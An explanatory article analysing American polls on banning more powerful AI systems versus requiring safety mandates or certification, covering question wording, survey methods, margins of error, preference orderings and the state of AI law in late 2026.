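# Public opinion on banning larger AI systems versus requiring safety certification

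## The policies being compared and how polls measure support for them

In American polls on regulating the most advanced artificial intelligence, most respondents would rather require developers to take safety measures than ban them from building more powerful systems. When the only alternative to a ban is no regulation, more respondents choose the ban.

Both results are based mainly on questions that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling and research group, asked Americans in January 2025 and again, with changes, in June 2026. Each question compared two of three policies: a ban on larger systems, a safety mandate and no regulation. The ban and the mandate are easy to confuse because under either one a company may have to wait until somebody is satisfied that its system is safe, but they differ in what the company may do while it waits.

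### What "larger" means

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Later stages reward the model for good answers, such as computer code that runs correctly. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so they find out what a model can do largely by testing it afterwards.

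A "larger" system may have more parameters, more training data, or more computing power behind its training. Computing power ties the other two together. For the usual kind of model, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. (Some designs use only part of the model for each token, and then only the active parameters count. Such a model can grow in one sense and not in another.)

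Lawmakers use size as a stand-in for capability because a company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but can test capability only once there is a model to test. For years size was also a fairly good guide, because more computing power reliably gave better predictions and broader skills. It is still only a rough one. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list did not include Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Outsiders can only estimate computing power and companies publish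 little about it, so the omission may reflect missing information rather than a small model. A rule based on size would therefore need someone with access to the companies' figures.

The January 2025 survey question conflates the size of AI systems with their power. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), which gives the full wording and results, the ban covers systems "larger than those currently in existence" in one sentence and "more powerful systems" in the next.

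### What each policy stops, and when

The ban applies before a company builds a larger system. It makes larger systems illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe. Respondents don't learn who would judge the proof, or how researchers could test a system that nobody may build. Presumably the evidence would have to come from theory and experiments on existing models.

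Certification applies later than a ban, between building and release. Under the January 2025 mandate, companies must take safety and security measures, and may release a model only after a government board certifies that they have accounted for extreme risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Before certification, they may train a model of any size and use it internally. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Unlike a ban on building, a certification requirement would not have covered that month of use.

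A safety mandate need not include certification. The June 2026 version, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), requires safety measures and guardrails but does not include a board or an approval step. So only the January 2025 poll compares support for certification with support for a ban.

Under no regulation, nothing stops a system at any stage. Users answer for any illegal activity, and developers face no additional rules.

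### Where the idea of a ban came from

The ban entered public debate in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but the leading companies kept training.

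In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The 2023 letter covered any model more powerful than the best one then available, whereas the 2025 statement covered only superintelligence and left companies free to improve their products below that level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Since even a signatory describes the proposal this way, survey respondents can hardly be expected to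 distinguish clearly between bans and safety mandates.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 combines the two policies. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies would also have to file their plans before development begins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Poll respondents cannot choose a ban followed by certification when a question offers only one or the other. The bill is not law. The head of one safety group, the Alliance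 for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### The law in December 2026

No federal or state law in the US bans AI systems above a given size, and none whose details are known requires a certificate before release. The European Union has neither rule. The table sets out the main rules.

| Rule | Which models | What developers must do | Approval before release? |
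|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Nothing; they may give the government early access | No |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Much the same, with faster reporting | No |
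| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Above a computing threshold, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits | No |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Above 10²⁵ operations, or any model the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure systems | No, but officials can restrict sales |

All three state laws use size to trigger duties. A company that crosses 10²⁶ operations must meet those duties, and can then go on to 10²⁷. Illinois goes furthest by requiring audits. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly survey, describes them as the first that any state has required, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that they begin in 2028. The auditor checks a company's safety practices but does not license its models. Cappelletti also mentions a California law calling for independent oversight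 of AI companies, which Newsom moved to speed up by executive order in September. If that oversight included the power to hold back models, California would be closer to certification than the table suggests.

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Companies don't need permission to release a model there, but they can later lose the right to sell it. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

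The federal position is harder to classify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says the order must not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government's later actions looked less voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing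 System* argues that these events show the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, had reached the same view by late June.

They have a point about the practical effect, but the federal scheme differs from the certification that respondents read about in January 2025. That policy had a board, a legal duty and a stated list of extreme risks, while the federal scheme has a classified test of hacking ability. The administration had still not published the scheme's rules by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. The scheme also lacks a statute, and a writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, expects courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that Congress had not authorised.

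The companies disagree with certification at this step. According to Transformer's summary, OpenAI's June 2026 proposals would require government evaluation of the most capable models but give evaluators no power to "approve or block deployments". Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

None of the three policies being compared is the status quo. Developers already have legal duties in California and Europe, so "no regulation" would mean less regulation than now, while certification and the ban would each mean much more.

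### How the questions work

A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between policies, usually with a "not sure" option. In June 2026, AIPI asked respondents to choose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models, and 65% chose required review while 22% chose voluntary.

A single-policy question measures support for or opposition to one proposal, without listing alternatives. In the same survey, 59% supported government safety testing of AI models and 23% opposed it. Someone who supports testing here might still prefer a stricter or looser policy if it were listed.

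Weighting corrects a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. If women are 52% of voters but 60% of those who reply, the pollster multiplies the weight of each woman's answer by 52/60, or 0.87, and each man's by 48/40, or 1.2. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its write-up of the June survey, lists gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote as the weighting targets. AIPI also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can only correct differences that the pollster measures, so it doesn't correct for, say, an unusual interest in technology among people who answer online surveys.

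The margin of error is the range of luck in who happened to be sampled. With a margin of 4.2 points, AIPI's 59% for safety testing means something like 55% to 63%. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which gives 3.1 points for June's 1,007 likely voters when *p* is one half. AIPI's larger figure probably allows for weighting, which costs precision; 4.2 points is what about 545 unweighted replies would give. A gap between two answers has a wider margin than either answer alone, so the 43-point lead for required review is good to about 7 points. Comparing the two AIPI surveys adds the luck of both. January 2025 had a margin of 3.5 points, and a share near one half would have to move by about 5.5 points between the surveys before chance became an unlikely explanation. None of this arithmetic covers the effect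 of wording.

### Who runs the polls

AIPI calls its work independent research, but TIME's description of it as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI seems safer. It ran the January 2025 survey for the publication Transformer, which first reported the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In AIPI's *New Polling*, an official of the AI Policy Network, which wants AI legislation, refers to an AIPI survey as "our polling". In AIPI's favour, it publishes the full wording of its questions and reports that YouGov got closely similar results when it repeated a set of them in 2023.

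In AIPI's June survey, the three questions that compare the ban, the mandate and no regulation include no arguments from critics. Respondents read what each policy would do, but nothing about slower innovation or any other drawback. AIPI describes its central June questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", which fits some of the survey's other questions but not the published wording of these three.

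FLI both campaigns and polls. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to come from a survey in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and to count every other answer as opposition to a race. ControlAI, a London campaign group that seeks binding limits on superintelligence, also commissions polls. AI companies do too; GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic sponsored a 2026 survey of Massachusetts voters on AI regulation.

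Other surveys come from organisations that don't campaign for AI rules, the best known being the Pew Research Center and Gallup. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 on proposals before Congress. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of about 1,300 adults each from a probability-based panel, whose members researchers recruit by random selection. AIPI instead uses opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, which can affect the answers. Verasight, a commercial firm, mixes random recruitment by post and text message with online advertising-style targeting, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*.

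A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which policies a poll lists and how attractive each one sounds than to make its percentages false. The direct comparison of a ban with certification comes from an advocacy pollster, so its exact wording matters a good deal.

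## Direct choices between a ban, safety mandates and no regulation

AIPI surveyed 1,228 people in January 2025 and 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Both surveys asked about every pair of the three policies. Respondents read short descriptions of two policies, then chose one or answered "not sure".

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 48%, no regulation 18%, not sure 34% | Ban 63%, no regulation 17%, not sure 20% |
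| Mandate or ban | Mandate 58%, ban 20%, not sure 22% | Mandate 66%, ban 21%, not sure 13% |
| Mandate or no regulation | Mandate 73%, no regulation 7%, not sure 20% | Mandate 78%, no regulation 8%, not sure 14% |

(For the June choice between the ban and no regulation, the AI Policy Institute's toplines print 19% "not sure" and its report prints 20%. The difference is rounding.)

Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, 63% chose the ban over no regulation but only 21% chose it over a safety mandate, although AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times.

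### What respondents read

AIPI's ban would end once research had proved more powerful systems safe. Because the January 2025 mandate included certification, the ban and the mandate offered that year would both hold systems back until someone showed that they were safe enough, the ban before they were built and the mandate before they were released.

The ban also sets a much stricter standard than certification. Under the ban, research has to "prove" that the systems would be safe, while under certification a company has to satisfy the board that it has "properly accounted for extreme risks". Nobody can prove that a car is safe, even if its maker can show that it has accounted for the risk of brake failure. If "prove" is taken literally, the ban might last a very long time, though a respondent who took the word in its everyday sense could expect the ban to end within a few years.

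Certification also works company by company, so one developer could pass while another failed. The ban seems to lift for everyone at once or not at all, and it does not cover systems that people already use. The mandate covers each company's "most advanced models", presumably including those already on the market, so someone whose main worry is today's chatbots has a reason to choose it even if they would happily stop the next generation too.

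AIPI changed several parts of the questions before June 2026:

| Part of the question | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under the ban | "Larger" than existing ones, then "more powerful" | "More powerful" throughout |
| Name of the mandate | Safety mandates | Regulatory guardrails |
| Approval before release | By a government oversight board | None |
| Extreme risks in the mandate | Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Bioweapons and AI evading human control |
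| What falls on users under no regulation | "All regulation" | "All responsibility for illegal activity" |

For mandates that include certification, the figure to cite is the 73% from January 2025 rather than the 78% from June 2026, because the June 2026 question left out the board.

Removing the board also makes the mandate less like the ban. The June version requires developers to build in guardrails but not to get permission, so the ban is the only option that would make them wait. Support for the mandate over the ban still rose from 58% to 66%, so the board's power to refuse a dangerous model may not have been the main reason respondents chose the mandate in 2025. But AIPI also changed the policy's name, one of the risks and the sample at the same time, and any of these changes could have hidden a loss of support from removing the board.

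The AI Policy Institute had used the certification text before 2025. In early June 2024, it described four approaches to 1,481 voters, ranging from a pause to free development. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred the safety mandate with a board and 24% preferred self-regulation. These shares add up to 104%, so respondents can't have been choosing a single favourite, even though the write-up says the question "forced" them to choose between approaches. The write-up also omits the figure for the pause. The paired questions of 2025 and 2026 are much easier to interpret.

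The description of no regulation gives respondents little reason to choose it, while the mandate's description mentions bioweapons and the ban's mentions proof of safety. An advocate of light regulation would be unlikely to consider this wording fair, and milder versions of deregulation get more support.

What "no regulation" would mean in practice also changed between the surveys. In January 2025 it was close to existing US policy. On the second day of that survey, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs to the government. By June 2026, no regulation would have meant repealing California's law. Few respondents are likely to have known this.

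### Why winning every pair matters

Voting theorists call an option that beats each of the others in a direct choice a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote about elections in the 1780s. One of his discoveries was that there may not be such an option. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups with these rankings:

- ban, then mandate, then no regulation
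- mandate, then no regulation, then ban
- no regulation, then ban, then mandate

Two of the three groups prefer the ban to the mandate, two prefer the mandate to no regulation, and two prefer no regulation to the ban. Every policy loses to another one, so the winner depends on which pair a pollster asks about. In both AIPI surveys, the mandate instead ranks first, the ban second and no regulation last, and the order is the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

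Unsure respondents could not have changed the mandate's win over the ban. In January 2025, 22% of respondents were unsure between the two, and if they had all chosen the ban, the mandate would still have won by 58% to 42%. The ban's lead over no regulation was less secure that year. In that choice, 34% were unsure, and if they had all chosen no regulation, it would have won by 52% to 48%. By June 2026, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, so the ban would have won however the unsure respondents had chosen.

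A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a small minority. Suppose 45% of people most want a ban, 45% most want no regulation, and 10% most want a mandate. If everyone in the first two groups ranks the mandate second, it beats each rival by 55% to 45%.

The mandate did better than that in AIPI's surveys. In June 2026, 66% chose it over the ban and 78% chose it over no regulation. Those two groups together come to 144% of the sample, so at least 44% must belong to both. The same sum for January 2025 gives at least 31%. As for the other policies, anyone whose favourite is the ban should choose it over a mandate, which puts a ceiling of 21% on such people in June. The ceiling for no regulation is 8%. (This assumes that people answer consistently, and some surely don't.)

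Still, the mandate benefits from lying between the other two policies on a scale from strict to loose. Here is one set of rankings that would reproduce the June results among people who picked a side:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| Mandate, ban, no regulation | 55% |
| Ban, mandate, no regulation | 24% |
| Mandate, no regulation, ban | 12% |
| No regulation, mandate, ban | 9% |

Other sets would fit as well, but in this one nobody ranks the mandate last. People who want a ban prefer the mandate to no regulation, and people who want no regulation prefer it to a ban. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences fit a single scale in this way, the favourite of the person in the middle wins a majority vote against any other option. A middle policy therefore has an advantage whenever neither end of the scale has majority support. Pollsters have a good deal of influence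 over which policy counts as the middle, because they choose the two ends.

### How many people want the ban only as an alternative to no rules

The same people answered all three questions in June 2026, and the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) list 1,007 respondents for each. Readers can therefore calculate the minimum number of people who changed their answer about the ban when the alternative changed.

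In June, 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 21% chose it over the mandate. Suppose that every person in the 21% was also in the 63%. Then 63 − 21 = 42% of all respondents chose the ban in one question and did not choose it in the other. If some of the 21% were not in the 63%, the number who dropped the ban is higher still. In general,

share who chose the ban only against no regulation ≥ share for the ban against no regulation − share for the ban against the mandate.

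For January 2025 this gives 48 − 20 = 28%. The AI Policy Institute's toplines for that survey give no indication that the questions were put to different people, so the minimum should hold there too. Rounding could change either figure by about a point.

At least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation in June 2026 did not choose it when a safety mandate was available (42 out of 63). In January 2025, the share was at least 58%.

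Some people who gave up the ban became unsure instead of choosing the mandate, so the minimum share who switched from the ban to the mandate is lower. In June, the two answers had 63% and 66%, which add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents gave both. In January 2025 the corresponding minimum is only 6%, so that survey is compatible with many of those who gave up the ban being unable to decide what they wanted instead.

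All of these are minimums, and the true numbers are probably higher. AIPI could calculate the exact numbers by tabulating the answers to one question against the answers to another, but its published tables break the answers down only by party, age, education and so on.

### Did support for a ban rise?

The share of respondents choosing the ban over no regulation rose from 48% to 63% between the surveys. That is far more than chance would explain, but it is less clear that Americans' support for a ban grew by 15 points.

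Most of the increase coincides with a fall in the share of unsure respondents, from 34% to 20%. Among respondents who picked a side, support for the ban rose from 73%, or 48 ÷ (48 + 18), in January 2025 to 79%, or 63 ÷ (63 + 17), in June 2026. This 6-point rise is around the limit of what chance could produce in samples of this size.

If the people who picked a side had split as they did in 2025, the fall in unsure answers alone would have raised support for the ban from 48% to about 58% of the whole sample. So roughly 10 points of the 15-point rise come from fewer unsure answers, and the other 5 come from a split more favourable to the ban.

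This calculation assumes that unsure respondents would have divided like everyone else, which may be wrong. As the unsure group shrank, support for no regulation went from 18% to 17%, whereas a proportional split would have raised it to about 22%. Nearly all of the additional answers went to the ban, which could reflect a real change of mind, the new wording or the new sample.

Results for the other two pairs changed less. Among people who picked a side, the share choosing the mandate over the ban rose from 74% to 76%, and the share choosing it over no regulation stayed at 91%. The mandate's apparent gains of 8 and 5 points came almost entirely from a drop in unsure answers.

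The sample is part of the reason for that smaller number. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed likely voters in June 2026, while the January 2025 toplines list no such restriction, and people who don't vote are more often unsure. When the June poll asked about a ban versus no regulation, 33% of those who didn't vote in 2024 or backed neither main candidate were not sure, compared with 20% of Trump voters and 16% of Harris voters. AIPI gave this group little weight because it wanted a sample of likely voters, and non-voters make up only 5% of the weighted total.

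Roughly a third of eligible Americans did not vote in 2024. If non-voters made up a third of the June sample, "not sure" would rise from about 19% to 23%, and support for the ban would fall from 63% to 60%. So a change in who answered might explain 4 of the roughly 14 points by which "not sure" fell. It could explain somewhat more, because non-voters whom AIPI classes as likely to vote next time probably follow politics more closely than other non-voters. But it is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

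Two other AIPI surveys help with the timing. Both used almost exactly the June wording and sampled likely voters in places with close elections. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) covers 2,830 people in ten House districts in January 2026. The February tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) cover eight states with competitive Senate races, where about 3,800 people answered these questions.

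| Survey | Ban or no regulation | Mandate or ban | Mandate or no regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House districts, January 2026 | 62–20, not sure 18 | 64–22, not sure 14 | 81–8, not sure 11 |
| Senate states, February 2026 | 60–15, not sure 24 | 59–24, not sure 17 | 81–6, not sure 14 |

The three policies rank in the same order in both surveys and in each of the eight states. When respondents chose between the ban and no regulation, support for the ban ranged from 49% in Alaska to 66% in Maine and Ohio.

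Support for the ban in the House districts was already 62% in January 2026, five months before the national survey and three months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos. These figures don't show that alarm over Mythos turned voters towards a ban. Either opinion moved during 2025, or the new wording and the switch to likely voters produced much of the rise. The comparison is loose because contested districts aren't the whole country.

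The February results are also evidence against a steady trend towards mandates. In the Senate states, 59% chose the mandate over the ban, almost the same as the 58% in January 2025. Among people who chose one or the other, 71% chose the mandate, the lowest share in the four surveys.

AIPI could separate changes in opinion from the effects of wording by giving a random half of a new sample the 2025 text and the other half the 2026 text. Its June report mentions such split-sample experiments, but all 1,007 respondents got the same version of these three questions.

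### What people mean when they choose the ban

According to the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), support for the ban looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition. The minimums above are good evidence for this, because most people who chose the ban over no regulation dropped it once a safety mandate was also an option. AIPI found a similar drop in support when it asked about banning local data centres.

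Transformer overstated the January 2025 result when it reported that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it go ahead unchecked. The ban applied only to systems larger than existing ones, so companies could have kept improving and selling the systems they had. Support for the ban was also short of a majority, at 48%, with another 34% unsure.

A more careful argument for taking the ban's support at face value is that about a fifth of respondents chose it even when a mandate was available (20%, 22%, 24% and 21% in AIPI's four surveys). A wish to avoid an unregulated industry doesn't explain their choice, because the mandate would also have prevented one. They outnumber those who chose no regulation over a mandate by more than two to one.

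The other supporters of the ban may also have been sincere, since people can be willing to accept a policy even if they would prefer one that isn't available. If Congress can't agree on a safety mandate, the real choice may be between a ban and no regulation. When asked to choose between those two, 63% of likely voters chose the ban. Respondents who found both unacceptable could answer "not sure".

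A poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, is harder to reconcile with either view. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that respondents preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%. Among those who picked a side, 78% chose regulation, close to AIPI's 74% to 76%. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, only 30% favoured the ban and 34% unregulated development. The mandate-like option is still the most popular, but the order of the other two is no longer clear.

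In Searchlight's poll, an outright ban on further research got less than half the support that AIPI's poll found for a temporary ban on more powerful systems. If people chose AIPI's ban only to avoid leaving the industry unregulated, Searchlight's ban should have been about as popular. The polls differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, but it suggests that the details of AIPI's ban also attract people.

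The most likely detail is the condition that systems must first be safe. In a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. In AIPI's June survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. Both figures come from campaigning organisations, and statements of this kind are easy to agree with, so the percentages may overstate support. But if people want this condition, that would explain why they choose a temporary ban over no regulation and still prefer certification, which imposes a similar condition at a later stage.

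The June 2026 mandate fits this explanation less well, since it was easily more popular than the ban despite having no approval step. Respondents may have assumed that companies which "have to incorporate guardrails" could not release a model without them. Or perhaps most people want someone to make AI safe and have no strong view about whether developers should have to stop in the meantime.

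## Rating one policy alone versus choosing between policies

In each of two polls from the second half of 2025, about two-thirds of Americans surveyed supported a pause on advanced AI when the question named no other policy. When AIPI asked people to choose between a ban and a safety mandate, only about a fifth chose the ban. The wording differed, but a gap like this could appear even with the same wording, because people can approve of several policies and still prefer one.

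A voter might rate a certification mandate 8 out of 10, a ban 6 and no regulation 2. She would probably support the ban if a pollster asked only about that, and she would choose it over no regulation. If the mandate were also an option, she would choose the mandate, even though her opinion of the ban hadn't changed. With enough voters like her, a ban could have nearly unanimous support in one poll and almost none in another.

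A respondent's answer about the ban alone depends on what they think will happen without it. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing compares the ban with an industry that has few rules. Someone who expects a decent safety law compares the ban with that law and may well oppose the ban. A single-policy question is therefore still a comparison, but each respondent imagines the alternative, whereas a forced choice gives everyone the same one.

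Respondents also have to imagine a policy's costs unless the question mentions them. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Support was only 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, even though everyone knows that soldiers die in wars.

### Supporting a pause and regulation at once

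The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them online, through text messages and survey panels.

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI could pursue complex goals independently and match skilled professionals at many tasks, such as diagnosing illness or running a company's strategy. "Superhuman" AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work, including the design of better AI. Respondents read that companies were trying to build both kinds, and that proponents of each promise large benefits while critics warn of serious risks. The description of superhuman AI also included the view of many researchers that the step up from expert-level AI could take only months or weeks.

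Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks as reasons for or against development. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a larger share than called any listed risk a good reason not to. But if the questionnaire followed the order of the report, people had already considered human extinction and mass unemployment when they reached the policies, which few people do before they form a view on AI regulation.

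They then rated each approach separately, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with a neutral answer in the middle. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the main results:

- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.
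- 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

Those two shares add up to 137%, so if both come from the full sample, at least 37% of respondents supported both policies.

The overlap could be as high as 64% if everyone who wanted a pause also wanted heavy regulation. People can consistently support both, since a country could stop development now and let it resume slowly under strict rules, which is roughly what the Sanders–Casar bill proposes.

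Regulation led the pause by only 9 points in these ratings, but AIPI's mandate beat its ban by 38 points in January 2025 and 45 in June 2026. Those results could still describe the same public. In the made-up example below, 55% of people support both policies, and four-fifths of them like regulation better:

| Group | Share | Would choose regulation | Would choose the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 55% | 44% | 11% |
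| Supports only regulation | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Supports only the pause | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Supports neither | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 62% | 20% |

The support figures are FLI's 73% and 64%, yet a forced choice would come out at 62% to 20%, close to AIPI's result. The size of the overlap between supporters of the two policies is a guess, but FLI could calculate it from its data.

Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported *unrestricted* development, but heavy regulation was their most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. A country probably couldn't have both, so some people may give favourable ratings to most things.

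FLI's survey contains another 64% figure, which people could easily mistake for support for the pause. Respondents also picked a position on how superhuman AI development should proceed, and 30% said nobody should ever develop it, while about 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming it was safe and controllable. FLI adds these to get the 64%.

This second figure covers only superhuman AI, while the pause covers advanced AI in general. Nearly half of the people in the second group want a permanent prohibition. The pause's supporters may also be different people, since two groups of 64% can overlap by as little as 28% of the sample.

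The 95% that Max Tegmark cited probably also comes from the question about superhuman AI. FLI counts only the 5% who answered "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo, but respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which seems to describe how companies work now at least as well. Bryson Gillette combines the two answers for superhuman AI and gets 16%, which is still a small minority but about three times FLI's figure.

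### What people imagine when there is no alternative

Verasight asked a shorter question, without FLI's long descriptions, in a self-funded poll of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It asked whether respondents supported a proposal by some experts to pause work on AI that outperforms people at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

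Respondents heard that experts had proposed the pause, but heard nothing about its costs or the experts who opposed it. Because the pause would last until stronger regulations were in place, anyone who wanted stronger regulations had a reason to support it. The question therefore comes close to asking whether people want stricter rules, with a pause as the way to get them.

Unsure respondents make it hard to compare this poll directly with AIPI's. Among people who took a side, 80% favoured Verasight's pause. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 79% of those who took a side favoured a ban over no regulation, and 24% favoured it over a mandate. Verasight's respondents therefore answered much as if the alternative were no regulation. Verasight's wording may have encouraged this, since a promise of "stronger" regulations implies that the existing ones are weak. Most people may also assume that the government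 isn't doing much about AI. Either way, the 67% is weak evidence that Americans would choose a pause if a safety law were also available.

FLI's 64% has a similar problem. Its respondents rated several approaches in the same survey, but they could support the pause without giving up regulation.

### The same ban with two alternatives

The clearest case of a changed alternative comes from AIPI's June 2026 questions about data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI systems. The ban had exactly the same wording each time: no new data centres in the respondent's community. Only the other option changed. The AI Policy Institute got these results:

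| Choice | Ban | Allow data centres | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or data centres with no AI-specific regulation | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was regulated data centres instead of unregulated ones. The same 1,007 people answered both questions, so a change in the sample can't explain the drop. At least a third of the people who chose the ban over unregulated data centres did not choose it over regulated ones.

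The guardrails applied to the AI systems inside data centres, and could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. None of these would lower electricity bills or make a data centre quieter, so people who objected to the building itself had no reason to switch to guardrails. That may be why 38% still supported the data centre ban, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell to 21%.

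The results fit three explanations of why some people switched. They may have objected mainly to AI and seen the local data centre as their one chance to stop it. They may have liked the job protections, which AIPI's general mandate doesn't include. Or the word "guardrails" may have suggested a sensible compromise to people who didn't read the details.

AIPI misreads one of its own figures. Its report says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept a local data center offered alongside guardrails". These numbers come from a third question, which asked respondents to choose between a regulated and an unregulated data centre. They could avoid choosing one only by answering "not sure", so preferring the regulated data centre didn't mean they accepted it. When respondents could refuse a data centre, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated one.

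The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about new data centres without offering an alternative, and found that 49% of Americans opposed building them in their area, including 31% who were strongly opposed. That level of opposition falls between AIPI's two figures, as one would expect if some people imagined a data centre with rules and others imagined one without. But the two organisations sampled different groups and offered different answer options, so this could be a coincidence.

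Support for mandates depends much less on the question format. In the June survey, the AI Policy Institute found 59% to 71% in favour across three single-policy questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. In five forced choices between oversight and a lighter approach, 62% to 78% chose oversight. A mandate is most people's first choice, so it does well whether they compare it with a ban, no rules, or whatever alternative they have in mind.

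### Agreeing with statements

Some polls ask people whether they agree with a statement, which introduces another problem: acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Pew Research Center warns that less educated and less informed respondents are more prone to it, and that the effect is stronger when an interviewer is present. Online polls avoid the interviewer, but many people are poorly informed about AI policy.

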